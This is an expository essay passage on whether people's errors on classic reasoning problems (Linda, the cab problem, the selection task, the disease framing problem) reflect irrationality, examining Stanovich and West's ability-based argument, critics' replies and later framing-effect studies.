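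Stanovich and West used a problem about an invented disease, Digirosa, to test whether people consider base rates relevant at all, without making them calculate anything. A patient has a red rash, and the student picks which figures a doctor would need for a diagnosis. The textbook answer is three figures: how common Digirosa is, how common the rash is among people who have it, and how common the rash is among people who don't. Only 13.4% of students in the first experiment picked exactly these three.

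Students who asked for the rate of the rash among people without the disease had higher average SAT scores than those who didn't (1,122 against 1,080), but students who asked how common the disease is (the base rate) did not score higher. In a second experiment with about 600 students, the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths picked the base rate equally often (33.9%). Stanovich and West observed that these results match the controversy, since theorists agree that the rash rate among people without the disease matters but disagree about base rates.

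They concluded that students probably had two equally reasonable ways of understanding the task. The word "diagnose", for instance, may suggest treating the patient as an individual. They reasoned that if ignoring the base rate had been correct, more able students should have ignored it more often, and on the whole those students didn't. But it is hard to accept that both ways are equally good because, as with the medical test, the same evidence can leave the disease very unlikely or make it very likely, depending on how common the disease is.

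Two other well-known effects had almost no link with ability. One is overconfidence in answers to general knowledge questions, which Gigerenzer disputes on frequentist grounds. The other is the false consensus effect, in which people who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it do. Critics had argued that this is often sensible, because your own opinion is evidence about what people like you think.

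Stanovich and West count these results as a possible sign of a wrong norm, but a correlation near zero is difficult to interpret. It also means that limited capacity isn't what stops people from giving the textbook answer, which on their own scheme removes one excuse for the error. A bias that affected everyone equally would produce a zero correlation too. Cases in which abler people favor another answer, as they did in the cab problem, are better evidence against a norm.

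### Two systems

Critics had proposed interpretations of the Linda, card and disease problems that make the popular answers sensible, but the more able students tended to give the textbook answer to each. Stanovich and West explained this with a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds, System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and mostly unconscious. It interprets a problem in context, using background knowledge and guesses about what the speaker means. System 2, which is mostly what the SAT measures, is slow and deliberate and demands more mental capacity. It can strip away the context and apply a general rule to what remains.

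In the Linda problem, the two systems lead to different answers. System 1 leads people to treat the description as relevant and favor the feminist bank teller, while System 2, if it gets involved, leads them to notice that one statement includes the other. In the drinking-age problem, both systems lead to the same choice, because looking for underage drinkers means choosing the same cards that logic requires. Stanovich and West proposed that cognitive ability makes a large difference only when the systems lead to different answers.

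A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose System 2 finds the right cards for 20 of 100 more able students and 5 of 100 less able students. In the destination problem, System 1 misleads everyone else, so 80% of those who succeed come from the more able group. In the drinking-age problem, suppose System 1 also leads 60% of the remaining students in each group to the right cards. Then 68 of the more able students and 62 of the less able succeed, so the more able group makes up only 52% of those who succeed. System 2 still accounts for 25 of the successes, but its effect is hard to see because System 1 accounts for the other 105.

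Under this theory, Stanovich and West can accept much of what their opponents say. Reading intentions into a question may well be an adaptation that serves people very well in conversation, and in most situations both systems serve a person's goals. But natural selection favors whatever spreads genes, which isn't always what a person wants. People who use contraception, for example, enjoy sex while preventing the reproduction it evolved for. Stanovich and West suggest that in the rare cases where the systems conflict, System 2 more often serves the person's own goals, and that in this "very restricted sense" its interpretations are better.

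This last step goes well beyond the data. Students with higher SAT scores more often gave the textbook answer, but no one measured whether that answer served their goals or whether the popular answer had helped their ancestors. Stanovich and West could cite only general findings, such as that people with higher ability tend to do better at work and avoid more kinds of harm. The experiments give more support to the part of the theory about overriding a first answer. Evans and Stanovich (2013) kept this part but put less emphasis on two separate systems. In their version, fast processes supply a default response, which stands unless slower reasoning that relies on working memory intervenes.

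### What ability leaves unexplained

Even very able students often give the default answer. In the top quarter of the sample by ability, 55.6% committed the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem, compared with roughly nine in ten of the other students. In the same top quarter, 82.4% failed a selection task with a descriptive rule. A majority vote among the most able students would therefore reject the textbook answer on both problems. Stanovich and West look instead at how answers shift as ability rises, and on both problems they shift toward the textbook answer.

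Ability explains only part of who errs. To find out whether the rest was just noise, Stanovich and West predicted each student's score on each task from their ability, then took the difference between the predicted and actual scores. If only limited capacity and random slips caused errors, these differences would be unrelated from one task to another. Instead, students who did worse than their ability predicted on one task also tended to do so on others.

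The differences also correlated with students' answers to questionnaires about thinking dispositions, habits such as considering evidence against one's own beliefs or taking time to settle on a conclusion. Students who described themselves as more open-minded in this sense did better than their ability scores predicted.

The argument "All flowers have petals and roses have petals, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but it is easy to accept because its conclusion is true. To see the flaw, you have to imagine something that has petals and isn't a flower. Johnson-Laird and the psychologist Ruth Byrne hold that people test an inference by looking for a counterexample like this, and that they have no systematic method for doing so. Stanovich and West suggest that thinking dispositions affect how long someone keeps looking. Two students may be equally capable of finding the counterexample, but one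 stops as soon as the conclusion sounds right. Thompson (2018) similarly describes reasoners as needing both the capacity and the motivation to replace a first answer.

In *Who Is Rational?*, Stanovich concluded that the alternative explanations account for the gap between people's answers and the norm on some tasks but not all. The remaining gap is the Meliorists' best evidence from these studies that people differ in rationality as well as in capacity. It is also encouraging for them, since a habit of stopping too soon seems easier to change than a small working memory.

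However, this evidence depends on measuring ability well. The SAT covers only some mental abilities, and a person's score varies from one sitting to the next. Controlling for SAT scores therefore leaves some differences in ability, which could make errors correlate even if dispositions played no part. Later researchers reduced this problem by using several tests for each trait and analyzing what those tests have in common. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Hambrick and Engle, 2021) used this method with 331 participants and found a correlation of .54 between rationality and general intelligence. This is a strong correlation, but it should have been close to 1 if the reasoning problems were merely another intelligence test.

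## Whether agreement among able reasoners shows that an answer is right

In a commentary published with Stanovich and West's 2000 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, David Funder compared their use of ability scores to a check that teachers run on exams. Suppose a professor looks through the results of a midterm. On most questions, the students who did well on the rest of the exam also did better. On one question they did no better than anyone else, so it doesn't separate strong students from weak ones, and Funder would throw it out. On another, the strong students did worse, so the professor has probably made a mistake in the answer key.

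Test designers use the item-total correlation to measure how strongly success on one question goes with the score on the whole test. Stanovich and West made a similar comparison, using SAT scores in place of scores on the rest of the test. Funder thought that most of the classic problems passed this kind of check, but that a few, such as the cab problem, probably had the wrong answer marked as correct.

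But a sensible professor doesn't let the strong students decide whether the answer key is right. If the question asks for 7 × 8 and the key says 56, the professor keeps the key, whatever the class answered. Several commentators thought Stanovich and West had overlooked this.

### Norms and votes

Jonathan Baron, who studies decision making, argued that norms come from analyzing situations, and that neither the number nor the intelligence of the people who agree with a norm makes it more valid. If you add two drops of water to two others, some may merge and leave fewer than four. We conclude that counting doesn't apply to things that merge, not that two and two don't make four.

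Baron's example of a norm that defies intuition involves two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 white ones, and the other holds red and white balls in an unknown proportion. People prefer to bet on the first urn, even when they can choose the winning color and the first urn pays slightly less. Yet anyone can get an even chance from the second urn by tossing a coin to choose the color. If a share r of its balls are red, the chance of winning is ½ × r + ½ × (1 − r), which is ½ whatever r is. The smaller prize therefore makes the first urn the worse bet. Some scholars have treated the popular preference as a reason to reject the rule it breaks. Baron thought the rule could be right even if all participants and philosophers shared the preference.

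Stanovich and West agreed, but replied that Baron and several others had misunderstood them. They were trying to find out whether a particular norm applied to a particular problem, not to justify Bayes's rule or expected utility theory. In the cab problem, for example, the critics accept Bayes's rule but doubt that the city-wide share of Blue cabs belongs in the calculation. This is a good answer to Baron, but it limits what the method can show. SAT scores don't support the conjunction rule itself, which needs no such support. At most, they help show that the rule applies to the question about Linda.

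The psychologist Peter Ayton compared the method to an election with votes "weighted according to IQ", and remarked that science doesn't progress through elections. He also worried that when a question is ambiguous, people with more education or more interest in mathematics may read it mathematically while others don't. Ability would then predict the textbook answer even if both readings were equally reasonable.

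Stanovich and West replied that Ayton should complain about the critics who side with the most common answer, since they also decide by vote which answer is right. They also reported that training in mathematics and statistics correlated negligibly with performance on their tasks, and much less than ability did. This counts against the part of Ayton's explanation about education, but not the part about an interest in mathematics.

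Deborah Frisch objected that if more able people tend to accept the standard answers, researchers who reject those answers should be less intelligent than researchers who accept them, and nobody believes this of Allais or Gigerenzer. But a tendency among hundreds of untrained students needn't hold among a few eminent specialists who have studied the problems for years.

### A circle between tests and norms

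Adam Goodie and Cristina Williams argued that the method is circular. An ability test gives high scores to people who get the textbook answers to its reasoning problems. If researchers then use high scorers to decide the right answers to other reasoning problems, each standard depends on the other. Goodie and Williams imagined a "Tyranny of the Bayesians", in which one school of thought influences the ability tests and then cites the people who do well on them as independent support. Robert Sternberg, an intelligence researcher, similarly objected that the SAT is largely a reasoning test, and that Stanovich and West had therefore shown only that reasoning tests correlate with one another.

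They replied that they had usually given a vocabulary test and a test of abstract patterns as well, with similar results. Nobody disputes what the words on a vocabulary test mean, so using it to predict who gets the Linda problem right is not circular. The correlations also ranged from positive to negative, whereas they should all have been positive if disputed reasoning problems were just more ability tests.

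These replies remove the circularity that Goodie and Williams described, but the two kinds of test may still be loosely connected. Schools teach vocabulary, but also teach pupils to take exam questions literally and ignore details that don't affect the answer. A good pupil would then do well on both the vocabulary test and the Linda problem, even if the literal reading weren't the better one.

Mike Oaksford and his colleague Sellen used the same kind of evidence against a textbook answer. They found that people high in schizotypy, a tendency toward traits resembling symptoms of schizophrenia, gave more logical answers in a task with "if" statements. They inferred that logic was the wrong standard for that task, and Stanovich and West approved of the inference. Joachim Krueger, another commentator, distrusted such arguments because desirable traits tend to go together whether or not one justifies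 another. His objection has some force, since finding that kind people were worse at arithmetic would not be a reason to revise arithmetic.

### Understanding a rule without following it

David Hardman questioned the principle that people who understand a norm better are more likely to accept it. He pointed out that Slovic and Tversky had set out to test this idea, not to defend it, and that their data went against it. In another experiment, by Denes-Raj and Epstein, people tried to draw a red marble without looking, either from a saucer with one red marble among 10 or from one with between five and nine among 100. Many chose the saucer of 100, although it gave them at best a 9% chance, against 10% for the other. They often said they knew this but still felt they had a better chance with more red marbles.

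Stanovich and West answered that the principle describes a tendency and, like every principle in psychology, allows exceptions. In one of their earlier studies, students of high ability had agreed more with philosophy professors about the quality of arguments than with classmates of lower ability. Stanovich and West could have added that the people in the marble experiment accepted the norm, because they admitted that the smaller saucer was the better choice even though they didn't choose it. The experiment shows that people may fail to act on a rule they accept, which is no reason to doubt the rule.

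Stanovich and West again said that the dispute was about applying the norm when they discussed the lottery choices that Slovic and Tversky had used. Someone who wins nothing after turning down a certain million dollars in the first choice will feel more regret than someone who wins nothing in the second, where neither lottery was safe. If regret counts as part of the outcome, "nothing" is a worse result in the first choice than in the second, and the popular choices no longer violate the independence axiom. Stanovich and West acknowledged that counting regret this way is much more controversial than the axiom. They did not count it against the principle that it had failed to settle a question that also divides decision theorists. That seems fair, although disputed problems are the ones they wanted the principle for.

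Hardman also doubted that following the norms makes people better off. In a 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students who analyzed their reasons for choosing college courses were less likely to pick the highly rated ones. Stanovich and West accepted this result and agreed that people can be too ready to overrule their intuitions.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Ulrich Hoffrage objected that Stanovich and West had sorted people by their answers without finding out how they had reached them. In the cab problem, where the textbook answer is 41%, Stanovich and West counted anything from 30% to 70% as Bayesian. That range includes a guess of "fifty-fifty". It also includes 60%, which someone can get by subtracting the witness's 20% error rate from the 80% accuracy rate, without using the share of Blue cabs. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer had found that this kind of subtraction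 was the second most common strategy, ahead of Bayes's rule, among medical students and physicians who received their information as probabilities.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer compared each participant's answer with the answers that several strategies would produce. They also read the notes participants wrote while working and interviewed them afterwards. This let them identify people who had set up Bayes's rule correctly but made an arithmetic mistake. They found very few, which is more direct evidence against attributing wrong answers to performance errors than correlations between tasks are.

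Stanovich and West replied that they had tried finer categories and reached the same main conclusions. They also said that readers shouldn't take labels such as "Bayesian" literally. But the argument about these problems depends on who is in the Bayesian group. If it consists mostly of people who guessed or subtracted, their lower SAT scores are no evidence against using Bayes's rule. The objection matters less for the Linda problem, where the group that gave the textbook answer scored higher. Any lucky guessers in that group would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

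### Children who do better than students

Ralph Hertwig argued that explaining the Linda results by cognitive ability leads to the absurd conclusion that eight-year-olds are more able than Stanford students. Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget showed children 20 pictures, including 16 of flowers, eight of which were primulas. They asked, "Are there more flowers or more primulas?" The correct answer was given by 47% of the five- to seven-year-olds and 82% of the eight-year-olds. The Linda problem also depends on the relation between a group and a larger group that contains it, yet only about 11% of Tversky and Kahneman's undergraduates got the order right.

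Hertwig acknowledged that 82% is probably too high for that age. In Politzer's experiment with daisies, only 30% of seven- and eight-year-olds passed the standard version, though that is still well above 11%.

A second study used a problem much closer to Linda's. In 1995 Denise Davidson told children about Mrs. Hill, who is in poor health, wears glasses, has gray hair and wrinkles, and walks hunched over. The children judged how likely various statements about her were, including that she was "an old person who has grandchildren" and that she was an old person who has grandchildren and also works as a waitress. Second graders respected the inclusion rule 65% of the time, and sixth graders only 43%. Davidson concluded that older children are more likely to judge by representativeness.

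Stanovich and West saw no paradox. The word "more" in Piaget's question leaves less room for interpretation than "probability" does, so the children had an easier question than the students. They argued that younger children do better than older ones in some studies because they often haven't yet learned the stereotypes that mislead older children. For example, a child who hasn't learned to associate a boy's love of dancing with cooking rather than football won't be misled by that stereotype.

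Both explanations are plausible, but both weaken the argument from ability. If the first is right, the word "probability" makes the Linda problem ambiguous, as Hertwig had argued. The second implies that knowledge can cause errors as well as prevent them. Sixth graders are surely abler than second graders, yet they did worse on the Mrs. Hill problem. A teacher who followed Funder's rule would wrongly change the answer key, because the conjunction rule still applies to that problem.

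Ayton gave a similar example. Adults often continue with a failing plan because they have already paid for it, even though the money is gone either way. Young children seem to do this less. Stanovich and West suggested that adults have learned the useful rule "do not waste" so thoroughly that they apply it where it doesn't fit.

### When ability stops predicting the answer

Kahneman gave another reason in his commentary why abler people might miss a correct answer. The method works only for problems of medium difficulty, because able people can't favor an answer that hardly anyone finds without training. Kahneman thought the cab problem was too hard in this sense. People who don't know how to combine the two figures choose between them, and the abler ones choose the witness's 80%, the more plausible of two wrong answers, so their preference isn't evidence of which answer is right.

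Kahneman also predicted that the link between SAT scores and the Linda problem would vanish when people ranked eight statements, because the list makes it harder to notice that one statement includes another. He was wrong, since Stanovich and West had used the eight-statement version and found a large gap in SAT scores. But Kahneman regarded the list as a mild version of a stricter test, in which each person sees only one of the statements. Almost everyone who compares the chance of dying within a week with the chance of dying within a year will say the second is higher. People find it harder to give consistent answers when the two questions arise on different occasions, as they usually do in life.

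Stanovich and West later ran this stricter kind of test themselves. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008) reported seven studies in which many classic biases, including the conjunction effect and framing effects, were uncorrelated with ability. They later wrote that anchoring, base-rate neglect and outcome bias are also "quite independent of intelligence" when different people see different versions of a problem. In a 2000 commentary, Paul Klaczynski had reported similar results from three unpublished studies, in which the correlations between eight biases and ability ranged from −.11 to .14.

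These results change what the earlier correlations mean. The conjunction rule is equally correct whether people see one statement about Linda or two, but ability predicts the textbook answer only when they see both. The correlation therefore seems to reflect who notices that a rule is relevant when the problem gives them a chance to. Funder would discard a question on which strong students do no better than weak ones, which here would mean discarding a question whose answer key is correct.

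Ability still helped with some tasks. Stanovich and West found in the same paper that abler people were less prone to belief bias, less likely to choose the cards that the rule mentions in the selection task, and less prone to denominator neglect, the mistake that people make with the two saucers of marbles. Hardman had offered the marbles as a counterexample to the understanding/acceptance principle, but abler people do follow the norm more often on that task.

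The remaining task concerned probability matching. Suppose a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, in random order, and you have to guess each color in advance. Many people guess red about 70% of the time, which makes them right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They would be right in 70% if they always guessed red, and abler people are more likely to use this strategy.

According to Burgoyne and colleagues' summary, Stanovich explains that people can err because they do not notice that their first answer needs checking, do not know the relevant rule, or lack the mental capacity to hold back the first answer while they work out a better one. Ability tests mainly measure capacity, which makes a difference only for people who know the rule and see that they need to apply it.

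Myside bias, the tendency to favor one's own opinion when weighing evidence, fits this account. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) reviewed many kinds of studies and found that it has very little relation to intelligence. In one task, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and more able people did so as much as others. The correlation was higher, about .36, in the earlier task on evaluating arguments, but students in that task had been told to disregard their own opinions. More able people seem to be better at setting their opinions aside when told to, but no more inclined to do so otherwise.

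### Is there one ability to reason well?

In 2000 Krueger asked whether better measurement would reveal a general factor of rationality, as it had for intelligence, and whether that factor would be distinct from intelligence. In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a test with 20 parts. Scores on it correlated at .695 with scores on a short ability test of antonyms, word recognition and analogies, so the two tests share about 48% of their variance. This is much closer than the 2008 results might suggest. A long test measures people more reliably than a single problem does. It also has to score each person, so it can't easily include biases that appear only in comparisons between separate groups.

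In the study by Burgoyne and colleagues, which found a correlation of .54, about half of the participants had never attended college, whereas the earlier studies relied on university students. Its four rationality tasks were the selection task, Linda-like problems and two kinds of base-rate problem. On three of them, abler people more often gave the keyed answer. On the fourth, which resembled the medical test problem, abler people's answers were further from the key, as Stanovich and West had also found. Burgoyne and colleagues left this task out of their rationality factor because including it would have made the factor's scores hard to interpret. The decision is understandable, but it means that the correlation of .54 describes only the tasks on which abler people more often gave the keyed answer.

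Their scoring may have added to the problem. One question concerned a test for skin cancer, which 1% of people have. The answer counted as correct was 67%, and each person's score was the distance from it. Someone who had no idea and guessed 50% was therefore off by 17 points and did better than someone who ignored the base rate and answered 99.5%, who was off by 32.5. Hoffrage had warned about this kind of scoring, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other ways of scoring the task gave similar results. Burgoyne and colleagues suspect the wording, since some of the questions left out the rate of false alarms or gave it in a confusing way.

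They also have doubts about the other base-rate task, on which abler people did favor the keyed answers. One question describes Kurt, a single man who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. He comes from a group with about 332 farmhouse residents for every condo resident, and the keyed answer is that he probably lives in a farmhouse. If men like Kurt are 300 times as common among condo residents as among farmhouse residents, the odds that he lives in a condo are 300 to 332, a chance of about 47%. If they are 3,000 times as common, the chance is 90% and the keyed answer is wrong. Abler people may have chosen the keyed answers more often partly because they realized what the question was testing. If so, abler people can favor a keyed answer even when it is doubtful.

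Researchers have not settled whether the tasks measure a single ability. Burgoyne and colleagues found that scores on their three remaining tasks were still correlated after they controlled for general intelligence. But the common factor accounted for 74% of the variation on Linda-like problems and only 11% on the selection task, so it mostly measured reasoning about probability. Other researchers have often found more than one factor. In 2015, Predrag Teovanović and colleagues presented their results as evidence against a one-factor theory of rationality. In 2016, Simon Jackson and colleagues explained the correlations between reasoning tests entirely by three things: fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), how readily people become confident in an answer, and how much confidence they need before they act on it. If there is no single ability to reason well, someone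 who does well on one disputed problem isn't necessarily a good guide to the right answer on another.

More recent work suggests that abler people are usually more likely to give the textbook answer to base-rate problems. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* brings together studies in which people with better numeracy, working memory and cognitive reflection gave the Bayesian answer more often, whether the problem used probabilities or frequencies. In one, by Johnson and Tubau, people with low numeracy succeeded only when both the text and the numbers were as clear as possible, while people with high numeracy also solved more complex versions. This roughly fits Kahneman's argument about difficulty, which implies that abler people will find the Bayesian answer more often when enough people can find it.

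*Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* draws on more than 60,000 choices in tasks where people combine several uncertain clues. It tests whether reflection improves these choices or interferes with them, since people usually solve such tasks by intuition. People who did better on puzzles like the bat and ball made choices closer to a simple form of Bayes's rule, apparently by the same mental processes as everyone else.

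### Right answers that come first

Stanovich and West explained the link with ability by proposing that more able people more often override a tempting first answer. More recent experiments complicate this explanation. Wim De Neys and Bence Bago asked people to answer reasoning problems twice. People had to give their first answer within seconds while holding a pattern in memory, which left little capacity for deliberate thought. They could take as long as they liked over the second. Most of those who were right the second time had already been right the first time, so they had no wrong answer to override.

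Valerie Thompson and colleagues reported in 2018 that people with higher ability scores were also more likely to be right on their first attempt. Burgoyne and colleagues mention that these people may have practiced the relevant rules until they could apply them without effort. Stanovich and West had observed something similar in statistics teachers, some of whom can no longer imagine the basic rules of probability not being obvious.

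If practice is the explanation, able people may favor textbook answers partly because they have learned the textbook's rules. Their agreement would then be less independent than it looks, like newspaper reports that all rely on one witness. The negligible correlation with mathematical training counts against this, at least for university courses. But people could have picked up these habits much earlier, which course records wouldn't show.

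### How much a correlation should count

In their reply, Stanovich and West described their data as "weak diagnostic information" about whether a norm fits a problem. An example with invented figures shows what this might mean. Suppose you are 70% sure that the keyed answer to a problem is right, and that abler people favor the keyed answer 80% of the time when it is right and, because they are good at guessing what examiners want, 40% of the time when it is wrong. If you learn that abler people favor this one, your confidence should rise to 82%. If you learn that they don't, it should fall to 44%, which is a good reason to reread the question but not to reverse the key.

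If you start out 99.9% sure because you have a proof, the same bad news lowers your confidence only to 99.7%. The conjunction rule has such a proof. In the Linda problem, it remains uncertain whether the question asks for a mathematical probability and whether "bank teller" includes feminist bank tellers. The higher SAT scores of those who gave the textbook answer are some evidence for the textbook reading, though Hertwig's and Ayton's objections apply here. Experiments that change the wording test this more directly. The scores also can't show whether a student was entitled to read the question differently, which Jonathan Adler disputed in another of the commentaries.

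The textbook answers to the cab and medical test problems are less secure, because they depend on assumptions that the problems don't fully state. The correlations between people's reasoning ability and their answers therefore deserve more weight for these problems. They have been most useful as a warning of faults in a question, such as the confusing term "false positive rate" in the medical problem.

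## When a reading of the question is itself a mistake

A cook who is doubling a soup recipe misreads "1 teaspoon of salt" as "1 tablespoon" and adds two tablespoons, which makes the soup inedible. Nobody would blame the cook if the print was smudged, but if it was clear, misreading it was a mistake, even though the doubling was correct.

Jonathan Adler's 1984 argument about Linda's description helped start the conversational defense of people who choose "feminist bank teller". In the 2000 commentary, though, Adler denied that such a defense is enough to clear them of error. Their answer may be right for the question as they understood it, but they could still have been wrong to understand it that way.

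### Adler's missing step

As Adler reconstructs it, the defense is that a person reasoned well because their answer is correct for the question as they understood it. Adler objects that this doesn't follow unless the person also reasoned well in understanding the question that way.

He thinks people miss the gap because of a familiar mistake with the word "must". If John is a bachelor, he must be unmarried. John is a bachelor, but it doesn't follow that he had to be unmarried, since he could have married last year. The "must" applies to the link between being a bachelor and being unmarried, not to John. Similarly, "reasons well" applies to the step from the reading to the answer, not to how the person arrived at the reading.

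Adler's example is Piaget's conservation task, with two equal sticks instead of rows of counters. After an adult moves the sticks, a five-year-old may say that one is longer because the child assumes the adult moved them for a reason relevant to the question. Adler says that if a child over seven gave the same answer for the same reason, we would regard it as a defect in reasoning, because a child of that age should know that not everything an adult does while asking a question is relevant to it.

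Both children read the question the same way and answer it correctly on that reading, so they differ only in what we expect them to know. That makes the standard hard to apply to adults, because we have to decide whether a university student ought to know that a psychologist may describe a woman at length and then ask a question to which the description is irrelevant. A student who has taken exams for years probably should know this, but someone who has rarely taken a written test has a better excuse.

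Adler also separates inferences that a context requires from those it merely allows. An implicature in Grice's sense is required, because without it the hearer can't understand the speaker as being cooperative. In base-rate problems, such as the one about engineers and lawyers, the detailed description encourages participants to take "probability" in its everyday sense of being supported by the evidence, but doesn't require that reading. Adler suspects that people adopt it so readily because they have a weak grasp of how this sense differs from the mathematical one. If so, their reading results from the confusion that the experimenters set out to study.

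This is a good argument against treating a different reading as an automatic excuse. But when a context allows two readings, choosing either one isn't in itself a mistake. To show that the participant erred, Adler needs a reason other than the experimenter's private intention for preferring the mathematical reading.

### How to make any choice consistent

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that if we accept every way of understanding a decision, no choice can ever be irrational. His example was preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had reported in 1971. In a version with invented figures, bet A is a 90% chance of $10 and bet B is a 10% chance of $90. A person chooses A over B, but values A at $8 and B at $12 when asked to price them. These preferences are circular, because the person prefers B to $10 in cash, $10 to A, and A to B. The person would pay 10 cents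 to swap A for $10, another 10 cents to swap the $10 for B, and another 10 cents to swap B for A, ending up with the original bet and 30 cents less.

Broome showed that a finer description removes the contradiction. A person who chooses A over B turns down B, but a person who chooses between A and $10 does not. If "A after turning down B" is a different outcome from plain A, the person ranks it above B, B above $10, and $10 above plain A, so the ranking is no longer circular.

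Sometimes it is correct to describe the options more finely. A guest might prefer a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, yet take the small apple when offered the two apples, because taking the bigger one would be rude. The guest cares about being polite, so the description of the options should include it. But redescribing the options can explain away any violation of any rule. In the disease problem, one could say that 400 deaths described as deaths are a different outcome from 400 deaths described as 200 rescues, and then nobody's preferences would depend on wording alone.

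Broome concluded that we need "rational principles of indifference", which tell us when two outcomes are so alike that it is irrational to prefer one to the other. Without them, he argued, we would have no principles of rationality at all. Tversky had made a similar point in 1975 when he wrote that nobody can judge the popular choices between Allais's lotteries without first deciding whether regret is a legitimate concern.

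*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* disputes Broome's conclusion and defends the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. It argues that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the person, and isn't meant to judge that description. This may protect decision theory, but a psychologist who has to score an answer still needs to know which differences matter to the person. One way to find out is to watch what the person does next. Someone who really values A more after turning down B will refuse to swap it for $10, so the finer description is wrong about anyone who makes the swap.

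### Readings that hide a difficulty

The psychologist Mary Henle argued in 1962 that people's wrong answers nearly always follow logically from some version of the problem. Howard Margolis agreed in 1987, but thought this strengthened the case against the participants. In his view, "the locus of the illusion is shifted" to how they read the question, but the illusion remains. The question they answer can be "wildly irrelevant" to anything the words could plausibly mean, and he considered this substitution a serious error in itself.

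People may make such a swap because they can't solve the original problem. Stanovich calls this a computational escape hatch, and he and West suspected it in people who treat the selection-task cards as a sample. In another commentary, Linden Ball and Jeremy Quayle proposed that escape hatches are much more common. They had studied how people judge arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. On their account, people first try to work out whether the conclusion follows. If this overloads their working memory and they lose confidence in their reasoning, they fall back on whether the conclusion is believable. Invalid arguments are harder to assess than valid ones. People should therefore be less confident about them, and people with less working memory should rely more on belief when judging them. Ball and Quayle reported both results.

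These results fit the escape-hatch idea but don't quite establish it, because someone who falls back on belief may have understood the question and be guessing. A more direct test would keep the suspicious wording and make the intended problem easier. People should stick to the alternative reading if the wording causes it, but many should switch to the intended question if they were avoiding a difficulty. Asking them how they understood the question would not distinguish these explanations, because people can truthfully report a reading that they adopted only after getting stuck.

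### What "200 people will be saved" means

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on the disease problem. Ranald Macdonald argued in 1986 that it is unnatural to predict an exact number of cases, so ordinary readers add "or more" to "200 people will be saved". If "at least 200" means anything from 200 to 600 survivors, all equally likely, then Program A, the sure option in the first version, saves 400 people on average. In the second version, the sure option becomes "at least 400 people will die", which leaves between 0 and 200 survivors, or 100 on average. The gamble saves 200 on average in both versions, so someone who wants to save as many people as possible should take the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most people do.

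Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that the standard argument for treating the two versions as the same assumes, without stating it, that every number means "exactly" that many. In an experiment he published in 2014, participants answered a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, then reported how they had read the number in the sure option. Of those who saw the usual wording, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least".

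The usual wording may invite that reading. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, points out that the sure option doesn't say what happens to the other 400 people, while the gamble accounts for everyone. When Mandel added the missing outcome ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), only 24% read the number as "at least", 59% read it as "exactly", and the framing effect disappeared. However, only 50 people in this experiment saw the standard version. They also reported their reading only after choosing, which raises the same doubt as in Dulany and Hilton's experiment on Linda.

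Mandel also tried adding the word "exactly". With the ordinary wording, 58% chose the sure option when it saved 200 people and 26% when it let 400 die. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) repeated this experiment with about 98 people in each group, compared with Mandel's 38, and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" for years in a classroom version. Among 250 of his students, 63% chose to save 200 for certain and 25% chose to let 400 die for certain.

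Mandel replied that the two sets of results don't differ significantly. This is true but doesn't help his case much, because with groups as small as his, an observed gap of 16 percentage points is compatible with a real gap anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 40. Mandel also noticed, as Fisher (2020) reports in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, that people in the replication hardly distinguished "exactly" from "at least". They may have overlooked the word, or it may not matter much to their choices. In 2016 Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin added instructions designed to make people read the numbers as exact, and they still found a framing effect. The effect therefore probably doesn't depend entirely on people reading "200" as "at least 200".

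The best evidence on stating both outcomes comes from DeKay (2026), *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. In the study, 1,697 American adults each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives the percentage of choices for the gamble, with the sure options restated using the numbers from the original disease problem.

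| Sure option in the two versions | Gain version | Loss version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "200 saved" / "400 die" (the usual wording) | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| "200 saved and 400 not saved" / "400 die and 200 do not die" | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| "400 not saved" / "200 do not die" | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 |
| "200 saved" / "200 do not die", with only the good half of the gamble stated | 36.7% | 52.2% | 15.5 |

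Stating both outcomes removed more than half of the framing effect, but not all of it. Earlier studies usually found no effect with complete descriptions, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants. The "at least" reading correctly predicts the reversal in the third row, since "at least 400 not saved" makes the sure option look worse and "at least 200 do not die" makes it look better. But it can't explain the last row, where the wording still shifted choices by more than 15 points even though both sure options guarantee at least 200 survivors and the gambles match.

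DeKay thinks the remaining effect arises because "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". A model with this assumption accounted for the effect in both these data and an earlier set, though he had not planned the model in advance. If he is right, part of the framing effect comes from people treating the same outcome differently because of how it sounds, as Tversky and Kahneman had claimed.

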